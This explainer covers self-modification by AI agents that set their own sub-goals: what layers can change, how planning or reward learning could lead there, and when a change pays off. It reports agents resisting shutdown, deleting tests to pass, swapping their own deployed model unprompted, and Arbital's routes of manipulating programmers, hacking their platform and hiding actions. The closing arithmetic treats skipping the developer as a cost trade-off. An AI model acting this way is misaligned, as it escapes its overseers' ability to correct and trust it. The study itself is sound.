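# Self-modification as a strategy of AI agents that set their own sub-goals

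## Agents, sub-goals and the ways a system can change itself

In artificial intelligence, an agent self-modifies when its own actions change the parts that determine its later behaviour. Those parts are its instructions, its stored notes, the program code around it, the numbers inside its neural network and, at least in theory, its goal. The idea is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 that a machine could learn by altering its own instructions, and added that this "does not get us very far", according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

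Software that receives a broad goal and works out the steps for itself has revived the question. Nobody lists those steps in advance, and one of them might be a change to the software itself. Such a change need not be an improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite a classification by Roman Yampolskiy whose lowest level includes programs that alter their own code without necessarily performing better, such as polymorphic computer viruses.

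The running example is a coding agent that a company puts in charge of its web application with a single instruction, "Keep this working." The agent is a language model (a neural network that produces text) with access to a command line. It can read error logs, edit files, run tests and restart the server without a person approving each step.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is a system that observes and acts in pursuit of a goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a loop in which the agent picks an action and the environment returns an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far.

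The action space is the set of outputs available to the agent at each step. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a language-model agent's action space as everything it can write plus every tool it can call, so the coding agent's action space is enormous. The policy is the rule that maps the history to the next action. The world model, which Everitt and colleagues call a belief, takes the history and a candidate action and gives probabilities for what the agent will observe next. The coding agent uses its world model when it predicts that a restart will probably clear an error message.

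A utility function scores outcomes by how well they meet the agent's goal. In Everitt and colleagues' model each step gets a score $u_t$ between 0 and 1, and the agent's total is

$$u_1 + \gamma u_2 + \gamma^2 u_3 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes early results count for more than late ones. An ideal agent picks, at every step, the action with the highest expected total from there on. No engineer writes such a function into a coding agent. Its instruction and the habits that training left in the network do the job instead, more or less, so theorems about utility functions apply to it only as far as it behaves like an agent that has one.

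*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent like the coding agent as a pair of weights and scaffold. The weights are the numbers inside the neural network that training adjusts. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model, which holds its prompt, memory, tools and control logic. Together they determine the agent's policy. The same weights with a different prompt produce a different policy, so an agent can change how it behaves without changing its weights.

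An agent's world model may or may not include the agent itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and has no reason to think about his own brain, which is not part of the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so she can think about herself and also change herself. An agent's self-model is the part of its world model that represents the agent as something that can be changed. Only Emmy has a use for one. The coding agent resembles Emmy if its commands can reach the disk that holds its prompt files and scaffold, and is closer to Alexei if those files are on a machine it cannot access.

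### Sub-goals, and goals of an agent's own

The coding agent's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is "Keep this working". A sub-goal is an intermediate aim that an agent adopts because it serves another goal. When users complain of slow pages, for example, the agent may set out to reproduce the problem, then find the slow database query behind it, then rewrite that query. An instrumental strategy is a course of action that an agent chooses because it helps achieve a goal, not for its own sake.

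An agent can achieve a sub-goal without serving the goal behind it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants to save the world, takes up making money as a means, and creates a sub-agent that cares only about money. The sub-agent may then propose plans that earn a great deal but destroy the world. Similarly, a coding agent that has reduced "keep this working" to "make the tests pass" can reach the sub-goal by deleting the tests.

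The phrase "open-ended goal-setting" covers two different abilities. The coding agent derives sub-goals from a broad instruction that somebody else gave it. Other agents invent the goals themselves. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call these agents autotelic, from the Greek words for self and end. They define a goal as a pair $(z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. In standard multi-goal learning, an engineer supplies both, whereas an autotelic agent generates its own goals and its own reward for reaching them, and so builds up a stock of skills. For example, an autotelic coding agent might learn to write compilers even if no application needed one.

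This distinction matters for self-modification because if an agent working from an instruction changes itself, it does so for the sake of its task, and one can ask which task the change serves and how much it helps. An autotelic agent, which invents its own goals, could adopt a change to itself as a goal in its own right. Not every such agent can do this, since a robot whose goals are all target positions for blocks cannot represent a goal about its own code. What follows is mainly about agents that derive sub-goals from a broad instruction.

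### What can change, and for how long

The shallowest layer is the prompt and the rest of the context, which is the text the model reads at each step. If the coding agent writes itself a plan, that text steers its next moves and disappears when the session ends. Ren and colleagues exclude such temporary state from the agent's configuration, and Gao and colleagues require a lasting effect on the policy before they count an agent as self-evolving. An edit to a saved system prompt, by contrast, applies to every later session until someone edits the prompt again.

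An agent can also change its memory and skills, which are notes in a file or small routines that it stores for reuse. They outlast the session, and each is easy to delete because it is a separate entry. The agent in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) works on each task in rounds. In each round, a picker selects skills from a library, the agent uses them to write a solution, an evaluator runs and scores it, and a skill writer records the lessons, adding as many new skills as the agent asks for, or none. Most skills are about the task, but Ren and colleagues distinguish "meta-level" skills, which edit the agent's own prompt, tools or weights when the agent runs them.

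*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a written example of how to use a tool, which informs the model's reasoning, from the tool itself, which is executable code and adds to what the agent can do. A stored function can therefore enlarge the agent's action space, unlike a stored note.

Scaffold code governs what text the model sees, which tools it may call, when it stops and which actions need a person's approval. A change to this code lasts as long as the file does. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presents an agent that edits its own full Python codebase, with no separate agent making the changes. In the running example, editing one line could double the number of attempts the agent makes before it stops, or remove a request for confirmation.

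A model's weights hold the knowledge and habits it brings to every task and prompt. An agent can change its weights indirectly, by producing data for an ordinary training algorithm, or directly, by writing new values itself. Evidence that a model can improve itself by direct editing is very recent. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers on practice problems and up to 20 runs of itself per session, and blocked every training tool. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight sessions that used this protocol, it chose to leave its weights unchanged. None of the three smaller models in the same family improved itself.

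The Rio Times found no independent replication by 26 November 2026. It also points out that each session started from the original weights, so the gains do not accumulate. *Self-WSP* (2026), by contrast, lets edits build on one another. The edited model proposes the next edit if it solved enough additional questions across two practice batches combined and did no worse on either.

How permanent a change to the weights is depends on what one wants to restore. Lin and colleagues class such changes as irreversible because nobody can undo them precisely, as one can with edits to text. That seems right if the aim is to remove a single lesson from a network that has kept learning since. But an operator who kept a copy of the old weights can load it, though the network then loses everything it learned afterwards.

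Not everyone ranks the layers in this order. Zhang and colleagues treat scaffold code as the most fundamental layer, below the weights. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower and more stable. The weights are therefore the deeper layer if depth means how hard a change is to undo.

The deepest change an agent can make to itself is to its goal. Everitt and colleagues distinguish changing the policy, which alters how the agent acts but keeps its utility function the same, from changing the utility function, after which the future agent adapts its behaviour to the new function. A changed goal could last indefinitely, since the changed agent may have no reason to restore the old one. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will tend to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's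 future self still works towards it. A language-model agent's goal is stored partly in its prompt and partly in its weights, so an edit to either might change the goal without the agent intending it.

### Four things that people call self-modification

Suppose the coding agent behaves differently on Friday from how it behaved on Monday. That alone leaves open whether it modified itself.

When a developer trains an agent, an outside algorithm adjusts the agent's weights, using data and a schedule that people chose. Gao and colleagues call this "passive" learning. Even an agent that learns while it works need not modify itself in the theoretical sense. Everitt and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, a standard method by which a program updates its estimates of what each action is worth. The program's behaviour changes as it learns, but it follows one policy throughout, because they define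 a policy as something that takes in the whole history and includes the rule for learning from it.

In other cases, somebody built the agent to rewrite itself, as with *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. Such a system may well choose when and what to change, and Lin and colleagues make that autonomy part of their definition of a self-evolving agent, but the designer still decided that it should change at all. Fan and colleagues' model also belongs in this group, since its task called for an edit. SEAL, a system by Adam Zweiger and colleagues that The Rio Times mentions, is a mixed case because the model writes its own training data but a conventional algorithm trains it on that data.

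Self-modification is unprompted when an agent changes itself although neither the task nor the design called for it. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a test very close to the running example, run by the AI security laboratory Irregular. A coding agent powered by Alibaba's Qwen model had to maintain an application that translated plain language into an invented query language, "kelp". According to the prompt, users kept getting wrong answers to kelp queries, and the agent had to make sure that the assistant handled them. The agent had full access to the command line, and it ran on the same model as the application, so replacing the model for one replaced it for both. Irregular uses the term "agentic self-modification" when an agent switches the deployed model without an explicit instruction to train, update weights or deploy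 a new one. That definition covers both an agent that knowingly replaces its own model and one that alters itself as a side effect of repairing the application, but only the former has chosen self-modification as a strategy.

Finally, a laboratory may use one model to improve another. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* reports that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work for roughly 60 hours on an early version of the more powerful Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested more than 50 ideas and arrived at a training method with about 2,400 examples, which brought the early version much closer to the finished Opus 4.8 on ten behaviour problems. People chose what needed fixing, supplied the models and computing power, and judged the results. "Self-improving" is a fair enough term for the model family as a whole, but Sonnet 5 was working on a different model.

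### What a chosen self-modification needs

An agent can also change itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its future policy as surely as new code would. All that takes is some way for the agent's actions to reach its own parts. Self-modification as a strategy that the agent chooses needs four things:

1. Sub-goals that can concern the agent itself. "Fix the slow query" is about the application, while "stop misreading these logs" is about the agent.
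2. Some way of finding out that a change to itself matters. A self-model might predict the benefit, or the agent might try a change and compare the results.
3. A channel through which it can make the change, such as write access to its own prompt file, or a training script plus permission to deploy the result.
4. An evaluation that favours the change. Whatever the agent uses to compare its options has to rank the change above the alternatives, which include leaving itself alone and asking a person for help.

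An agent with full write access to its own scaffold may never form a sub-goal about it. Another agent may correctly work out what is wrong with its prompt but have no way to edit it.

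## How an agent that sets its own sub-goals could arrive at changing itself

A sub-goal about the agent itself has to come from the same process that produces the agent's other sub-goals. Agents use several such processes, and only some of them can produce a goal like "change my own prompt."

### How agents produce sub-goals

The simplest way for an agent to set sub-goals is to have a language model write them. AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, gives a model a high-level goal, has it split the goal into smaller ones, and works through those in a loop of reasoning and acting. Because each sub-goal is just a sentence, the model can write one about the agent's own prompt as easily as one about a database.

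Reaching a sub-goal is harder than setting one. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared AutoGPT with their own agent, also called Voyager, on four unfamiliar tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as making a compass. GPT-4 split each task into sub-goals for both agents, and each agent tried each task three times. AutoGPT failed in all twelve runs, and Voyager succeeded in all twelve. When AutoGPT could use the routines Voyager had stored earlier, it succeeded in four runs. But Voyager succeeded in eleven without those routines, so most of the difference probably lies in how Voyager checks its work and corrects its code.

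Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, handles goals differently. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an extra input next to the current situation, so one network can learn to pursue many goals. Colas and colleagues give a typical reward for such a goal:

$$R(s \mid z_g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(\varphi(s), z_g) < \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

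Here $s$ is the current situation, $\varphi(s)$ gives some of its features, such as the positions of blocks on a table, and $z_g$ gives the target values of those features. The agent gets the reward once the distance $D$ between $\varphi(s)$ and $z_g$ falls below a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. These goals can only specify features that $\varphi$ measures, so a robot whose goals are block positions cannot set itself the goal of changing its own code, however long it trains.

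An agent can also learn from failed attempts. If the robot aims for the left corner and the block ends up in the right one, the algorithm can relabel the attempt as a success at reaching the right corner. Colas and colleagues call this hindsight learning, and through it an agent can become good at things it never set out to do.

An autotelic agent, the kind that invents its own goals, supplies $z_g$ itself. It observes its starting situation, samples a goal, acts towards it and stores what happened. It then relabels the stored attempts, scores them with its own reward function and updates its policy. Finally, it updates how it represents goals, how it measures progress and how it picks the next goal.

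Colas and colleagues call any agent that selects its own goals "autotelic", even if engineers wrote the list of possible goals, so the label alone does not indicate the range of goals an agent can pursue. One of their examples is Agent57, a program that chooses, before each training episode, how to mix the reward from its task with a reward for exploring. They suggest reading the chosen mixture as a goal, in which case the agent defines its own reward function. Agent57 then comes fairly close to choosing part of what it pursues, though only within a mixing scheme that its designers wrote.

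### Voyager and what followed it

Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, used a language model to choose its own tasks. Minecraft has no fixed end, and players gather materials to make better and better tools. Voyager's prompt gave GPT-4 the overall goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible. It also described the agent's inventory, health and surroundings, and listed the tasks it had completed or failed. GPT-4 proposed the next task and wrote a program to carry it out. The agent ran the program, passed any errors back to GPT-4 and tried again, for up to four rounds. A separate instance of GPT-4 judged whether the program had achieved the task. Voyager stored successful programs in a library and retrieved the five most relevant ones for each new task.

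In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. When the researchers replaced Voyager's own choice of tasks with a random one, the number of items fell by 93%, because many tasks are too hard if the agent attempts them early. Voyager reached diamond tools, the highest level in the test, in one run out of three, and in none without its skill library.

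By the definition used here, Voyager did modify itself, because its stored programs changed how it acted later, even though the weights of GPT-4 stayed the same. But its designers built it to store programs and to propose only Minecraft tasks. Some of its failures came from the agent itself. The instance of GPT-4 that judged success sometimes did not count spider string as evidence that Voyager had beaten a spider, and the one that proposed tasks occasionally proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game. "Improve the instructions for judging success" would have been a useful sub-goal, but nothing in the loop led the agent to look for faults in itself.

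Later work extended different parts of the design. *VoyagerVision* (2025) adds vision so that the agent can attempt building tasks. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) adapts a language-model agent to set its own tasks outside Minecraft's recipe structure, and notes that such an agent's goals remain bounded by its implementation and system prompt, even if the prompt is as vague as an instruction to maximise its creative impact. *SIMA 2* (2025) presents an agent for many 3D worlds that improves in unfamiliar worlds using only experience it generated itself, though it still has trouble with very long tasks. Stored skills have meanwhile become a research area of their own. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) cites Voyager alongside newer systems such as Trace2Skill, which turns lessons from individual attempts into reusable skills.

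How much did Voyager really discover? *Lomekwi* (2026) splits the chance of a discovery into parts, using rotten flesh, an item that players mostly get by defeating zombies:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{see a zombie}) \times P(\text{recognise its use} \mid \text{see it}) \times P(\text{kill it} \mid \text{recognise its use})$$

*Lomekwi* calls these terms curiosity, recognition and efficiency. The recognition term was trivial for Voyager because GPT-4 had already learned from its training text that zombies drop rotten flesh, which a player new to the game would have had to work out.

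The same split applies to an agent's discovery that it can change itself. The coding agent would have to come across its own prompt file, recognise that the file affects its behaviour, and then edit it successfully. A language model's training text presumably contains a lot about prompts, configuration files and fine-tuning, so the model may already have learned much of what it needs to recognise the file's role, as it had with the zombies. But the training text cannot contain the fact that this particular file, on this particular server, is the agent's own.

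### The planning route

An agent can arrive at changing itself by working out in advance that the change would help. Suppose the coding agent restarts a healthy server every night because it misreads the time zone in the logs. It looks through its records and finds that the restarts caused the outages. It identifies the file that contains its instructions for reading logs, and predicts that adding a line about time zones would stop the mistake. It compares this with alternatives, such as asking a person or changing the log format, and adopts "edit my prompt file" as a sub-goal. The agent needs no special interest in itself to do this, because it can treat the edit like any other repair. It does have to predict the edit's drawbacks as well as its benefits.

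Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, claims that a consequentialist agent, meaning one that chooses actions by their results, would "by default acquire subgoals relating to its code" if it understood that it has code and that the code matters to its goals. The entry's example is an agent that wants only to make paperclips and whose code contains a shutdown procedure. Running the procedure would lead to fewer paperclips, so the agent will prefer that it not run. According to the entry, this preference comes from running the same code that contains the shutdown procedure, which makes the code inconsistent with itself.

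An agent without direct access to its own code could still try to change itself indirectly. Arbital lists several ways: breaking into the platform it runs on, using a robot to operate a programmer's console, manipulating the programmers into making the change, building a new agent with the code it prefers, or physically altering its own hardware. An agent that also understands that its programmers have beliefs might try to hide what it is doing.

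The claim is an argument, not an empirical finding, and its conditions are quite strong. "Subgoals relating to its code" also covers more than changing the code. An agent that backs itself up or guards its files against corruption has sub-goals about its code without changing it. Arbital adds in brackets that the default holds unless someone averts it, so a designer who prevents the outcome does not refute the claim. If one accepts the conditions, the argument shows that an agent can develop an interest in self-modification without anyone programming it in.

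Much of the work in the claim happens inside the word "consequentialist". Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles*, breaks the idea of a goal-directed agent into six abilities:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it picks among plans by the value of their outcomes.
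- Scale: its choices respond to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Each of these properties comes in degrees, and a system can have much of one and little of another. The planning route requires self-awareness, which gives the agent a model of itself, and planning that includes changes to the agent among its options. Consequentialism lets the agent choose such a change for its results. Scale matters because the benefit tends to come later, as when the coding agent spends time on its prompt tonight to avoid outages next week.

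Ngo thinks that training has to select for these abilities, and that they do not come automatically with intelligence. A model trained only to predict or to answer could become extremely knowledgeable and lack all six. He also gives arguments against his view. Agents trained in open-ended environments do better if they plan over long periods, so such training pushes them towards agency, and companies will favour these agents because they are more useful on broad tasks. He adds that an agent that can modify itself has an incentive to become more agentic, since that helps it reach its goals. The coding agent was developed under the conditions that he expects to produce agency: a broad task, real tools and a commercial reason to let it find its own methods.

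A planner may recommend changing itself even if it is not an agent. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* considers a "tool AI", which only recommends plans for other people to carry out. When someone asks it for the best plan that uses the resources at hand, those resources include the AI itself, which is perhaps the most capable of them. For many goals, the best plan will therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This step might not be obvious in the plan, which might involve copying the AI's software into another system as a side effect, or arranging for people to consult the AI constantly.

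One commenter held that a tool becomes an agent when it can represent its own internals and how they might change. Another answered that this ability does not amount to having goals. A third thought that a tool with a finite instruction, such as to make a certain number of paperclips and then stop, would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains.

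The most useful example in that discussion is a machine with two modules, A for problems of type A and B for problems of type B. Asked for the cheapest solution to a type-A problem, the machine sells module B online. Its owner may need module B tomorrow, but the request covered only the current problem. The machine needs hardly any self-model to do this, because its parts only have to be on the list of assets that the planner can sell.

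### The trial-and-error route

An agent can also come to change itself without planning to. If it learns from reward, it may do something that happens to alter itself, collect more reward afterwards, and so become more likely to do it again. This can happen without anyone, including the agent, knowing that the altered property exists. Arbital describes a pressure of this kind, in which a system that optimises for some result $Y$ can end up optimising an internal property $X$ that affects $Y$, even though it has no explicit model of the connection.

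*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test in which an agent's own action changes how it behaves. The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 when it reaches a gold coin, which ends the episode. A flask of whisky worth 5 points stands on the way. Drinking it sets the agent's exploration rate, the share of steps at which it acts at random instead of following its policy, to 0.9. The agent also receives a signal that shows whether it has drunk the whisky. It is supposed to walk around the flask.

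Drinking the whisky loses the agent more points than it gains. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, counts six steps for the route around the flask, which earns 50 − 6 = 44 points. The direct route is presumably two steps shorter, so an agent that could drink the whisky and still walk straight would earn 50 + 5 − 4 = 51. But after drinking, nine out of ten of the agent's actions are random. With four directions to choose from, it moves the way it intends with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325 and the opposite way with probability 0.225. In open space, that is an average net gain of one square every ten steps. The agent therefore loses roughly ten points for each remaining square, and half a square is enough to cancel the 5 points from the whisky.

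Whether an algorithm learns this depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Leike and colleagues used Rainbow, a learning program that combines several improvements to Q-learning, and ran it with two different update rules. Write $Q(s, a)$ for the estimated future reward of action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, with reward $r$ and new situation $s'$, the program moves its estimate towards a target:

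$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

In the Sarsa rule, $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, while in Q-learning it is the best available action, whether or not the agent takes it. Q-learning therefore values the whisky as if the agent would walk straight to the gold afterwards, and estimates 51 points for drinking against 44 for not drinking. Sarsa's estimates also account for the points the agent loses by stumbling after it drinks.

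The results matched this analysis. Rainbow with the Q-learning rule drank the whisky and scored lower, while Rainbow with the Sarsa rule learned to avoid it. Leike and colleagues also trained A2C, an algorithm that adjusts its policy directly, on their other environments. They left it out of this test because it does not explore by replacing a fixed share of its actions with random ones, so the whisky had no exploration rate to change. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) later rebuilt the game so that the flask mixes random actions into whatever policy the agent supplies.

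The Q-learning result depends on how Rainbow is set to update its estimates. Rainbow normally adds up rewards over several steps before each update, but Leike and colleagues switched this off because with three-step sums the program quickly learns to avoid the whisky. They also discarded the worst quarter of their 20 training runs to reduce noise. The experiment clearly shows how two update rules differ, but it doesn't measure how often learning programs harm themselves.

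Neither version of Rainbow had a self-model. The Sarsa version learned that a certain square leads to low scores, and it would have learned the same about a square with a trapdoor. If one of two equally short paths instead had a flask of coffee that lowered the exploration rate to zero from 0.2, its value before the whisky in these runs, Sarsa would estimate a higher value for that path because the agent stumbles less after drinking the coffee. The agent would learn to go that way, and so acquire a habit of improving itself without any representation of what the coffee does. Q-learning would estimate the same value for both paths, because it already calculates its estimates as if the agent never stumbles.

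#### Language models with the same flask

Language models can learn by trial and error without any change to their weights. Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on the whisky and gold task. The task description called the whisky an "item" worth 5 points and did not mention random actions. The model had to write out all its moves at once. With a fixed prompt, both models kept taking the item, and their typical final visible score was 1 point. Asking them to reason step by step made no difference.

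Gallego then let each model review three attempts and their rewards and rewrite its own instructions for the next round. Both models learned to avoid the item after one round, and typically scored 44. The agent thus used one change to itself, a better prompt, to avoid another that made it act at random. The same method did harm in a boat race around a small track. With a fixed prompt, Claude went the right way and typically collected 10 points of visible reward. After it reflected on its rewards and rewrote its instructions, it typically went the wrong way and scored −5, so the rewrite lowered even the reward it had reflected on.

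*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested models that did much better without any such learning. GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen models scored between 43.8 and 45.1, and GPT-5-mini scored 47.9. However, these models chose one move at a time and could see their last four steps, while Gallego's had to commit to a full plan. Çağatan and Zhao count the environment as nearly solved, with a maximum of about 45. But GPT-5-mini scored above that maximum, and no route around the whisky could earn 47.9 on a grid with Gallego's distances. GPT-5-mini may well have drunk the whisky in some runs and still reached the gold quickly. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence that the models learned to leave themselves unchanged.

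### What would block each route

Planning won't lead an agent to change itself if its world model leaves the agent out. Ngo suggests that an AI trained on abstract, third-person data might build a very sophisticated world model that doesn't include itself or its outputs. Planning also won't lead to self-modification if the agent considers only certain kinds of plan. One of his examples is a question-answering system whose plans all consist of solving one subproblem after another. A rule against editing certain files could also prevent self-modification, if the agent follows it even when breaking it would give better results.

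This supports a reasonable reply to Arbital, namely that a system may plan well without ever treating itself as something to be changed. A satellite navigation program, for example, compares many routes by their results and sends drivers around traffic jams, but it can only plan routes, not changes to its own software. More computing power would improve the routes without removing that limit.

Unlike the navigation program, whose plans cannot include changes to itself, the coding agent plans with commands and files. If its prompt and scaffold are on the same disk, it can plan changes to them too. It might still not modify itself, either because training never led it to connect those files with its own behaviour or because training taught it to leave them alone. But that would depend on its training, and the next model may be trained differently. How far current language models connect such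 files with their own behaviour is an empirical question.

Removing the self-model also creates a risk. A commenter on *Tools want to become agents* points out that a planner without one could devise a plan that accidentally destroys the planner, because it does not take into account that it can be damaged. For the same reason, a coding agent could unknowingly replace the model it runs on while repairing an application.

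An agent may also fail to arrive at self-modification by trial and error, because a learning algorithm can only reinforce a change that has happened at least once, and capable models may explore too little for that. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on four of the other gridworlds. In the boat race, the models soon learned to collect reward by stepping back and forth on one square, and they never completed a full lap. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence, which takes them straight to the nearest reward. In another of the gridworlds, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed this but did not prevent it. By the same logic, a model that can already do its task passably might never stumble on a useful change to itself. But if changing itself were the nearest source of reward, the model would probably settle on that just as fast.

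The reward also has to arrive before the training episode ends. If an edit to the prompt takes ten minutes now and saves an hour next week, but episodes last thirty minutes, the algorithm counts only the ten minutes spent. A planning agent could take the later savings into account, provided that its goals extend beyond the episode.

Finally, the agent has to be able to learn from its attempts. In Gallego's test, the models with fixed prompts took the same bad item round after round because nothing carried over between attempts. Freezing the coding agent's weights stops its training, but if the agent keeps a notes file, it can still try a change, see that the error rate fell, and record that the change worked. It then also has the beginnings of a self-model and can plan its next change.

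## When changing itself helps an agent reach its goal

Omohundro (2008) gave a very general reason for an agent to change itself. Some changes to its software or hardware would damage it, but others would help it reach its goals over its entire future, so their benefits can be huge. He expected almost all AI systems to look for helpful changes and make them.

### Why improvement serves almost any goal

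Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The agent picks the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Whatever the goal, some change to the agent would make it better at reaching it.
3. The benefit lasts for as long as the agent goes on working.
4. The agent can find the change and make it at a cost, and a risk, smaller than the benefit.
5. So the agent will make the change.

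Omohundro thinks neither the agent's goal nor the way engineers built it makes a difference. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he discusses the risk in the fourth premise. A change that subtly altered the agent's goals could make it behave very badly, judged by its current goals, for its whole future. He therefore expects agents to study themselves in detail before changing themselves.

The talk also argues that agents have reason to make their preferences consistent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, paying for every trip without ending up anywhere better by its own standards. Other agents can also exploit it by offering a series of bets that it willingly accepts but that together guarantee it a loss. According to Omohundro, competition creates pressure to fix only the flaws that some rival is currently exploiting,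 whereas an agent that examines its own design has an incentive to fix all its flaws, unless a repair would take too many resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the case for improvement in his instrumental convergence thesis, which he set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argues that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Cognitive enhancement is one of his five examples. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people wouldn't normally call filling out a tax return a drive even though it serves many of their goals.

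Bostrom finds the argument from consistency less convincing. An agent that never expects to meet a cunning bookmaker, or that doesn't bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it saves effort. If intelligence requires time or storage, an agent may even prefer less of it. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. But Bostrom expects a rational agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly at least in the special case where its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers.

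An optimal agent would gain nothing from changing its policy, because it already has the best one, though it might still want new tools or resources that give it more options. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) suggests that incentives to become more rational may apply only to bounded agents, which rely on approximations. Every agent built so far is bounded, so this restriction matters mainly for theorems, which tend to assume optimal agents.

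### When a change pays for itself

Suppose the coding agent completes 60% of its tasks. It has found a change to its scaffold that would raise this to 75%, but making the change takes as long as 20 tasks. If it has time for $N$ more tasks, it will complete $0.6N$ of them by leaving itself alone and $0.75(N-20)$ by making the change. The change pays if

$$0.75(N-20) > 0.6N \;\Rightarrow\; 0.15N > 15 \;\Rightarrow\; N > 100$$

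Now suppose that the change also has a 10% chance of leaving the agent useless. Then it pays if

$$0.9 \times 0.75(N-20) > 0.6N \;\Rightarrow\; 0.075N > 13.5 \;\Rightarrow\; N > 180$$

A fairly small risk nearly doubles the threshold because it halves the gain. The expected success rate after the change is 67.5%, only 7.5 points above the old one. The threshold rises to 340 tasks at a 15% risk and to 1,620 at 19%. At a risk of 20% or more, the change is never worthwhile, however long the agent works, because the expected success rate is at most 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, no higher than the old rate.

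The permanence of a benefit matters only to an agent that has a long future and cares about it. If a company starts a coding agent for an afternoon and then deletes it, the agent should do its work without changing itself first. The same applies to an agent that works indefinitely but gives later results too little weight. If each task counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the risk-free version of the change is worth making only if $\gamma^{20} > 0.8$, so $\gamma$ has to be above about 0.989.

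It also matters a great deal whether the agent can recover from a failure. Suppose a test script notices the 10% of cases that go wrong and restores the old version, at the cost of another five tasks. The agent then falls back to 60% instead of to nothing, and the change pays if

$$0.9 \times 0.75(N-20) + 0.1 \times 0.6(N-25) > 0.6N \;\Rightarrow\; N > 111$$

The script has to run outside the part the agent changed, because an agent broken by the change cannot repair itself. This gives agents a reason to prefer changing prompts and scaffold files, whose old versions are easy to keep.

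The example makes the agent's decision easier by assuming it knows all the numbers in advance. In reality it would have to estimate them. Even if it has firmly established the 60% from its records, a conventional statistical test needs about 80 tasks with the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. These can be real tasks, so the time isn't wasted, but the agent has to make the change before it knows whether the change works.

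### Cheaper ways to the same result

Leaving itself alone is rarely the agent's only alternative. Suppose it could write a log-reading tool in the time of two tasks, and the tool would raise its success rate to 70%. The tool pays for itself after 14 tasks. The bigger change now has to beat the tool, which even without any risk it does only if more than 272 tasks remain:

$$0.75(N-20) > 0.7(N-2) \;\Rightarrow\; 0.05N > 13.6 \;\Rightarrow\; N > 272$$

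With the 10% risk it never does, because 67.5% is below 70%. Keeping a tool for reuse is a mild form of self-modification, so the easier substitute for a deep change may well be a shallow self-modification.

Calling another model instead takes no upfront work but adds time to every task. If a better model completes 75% of tasks but calling it makes each task take 10% longer, the agent completes about $0.68N$ tasks. The risk-free change to itself is better only if more than 220 tasks remain.

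An agent that asks its developer to make a change loses little besides time, and the developer may notice a mistake that the agent would have missed. Bostrom makes the more general point that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Asking works less well when the developer is unavailable or would refuse.

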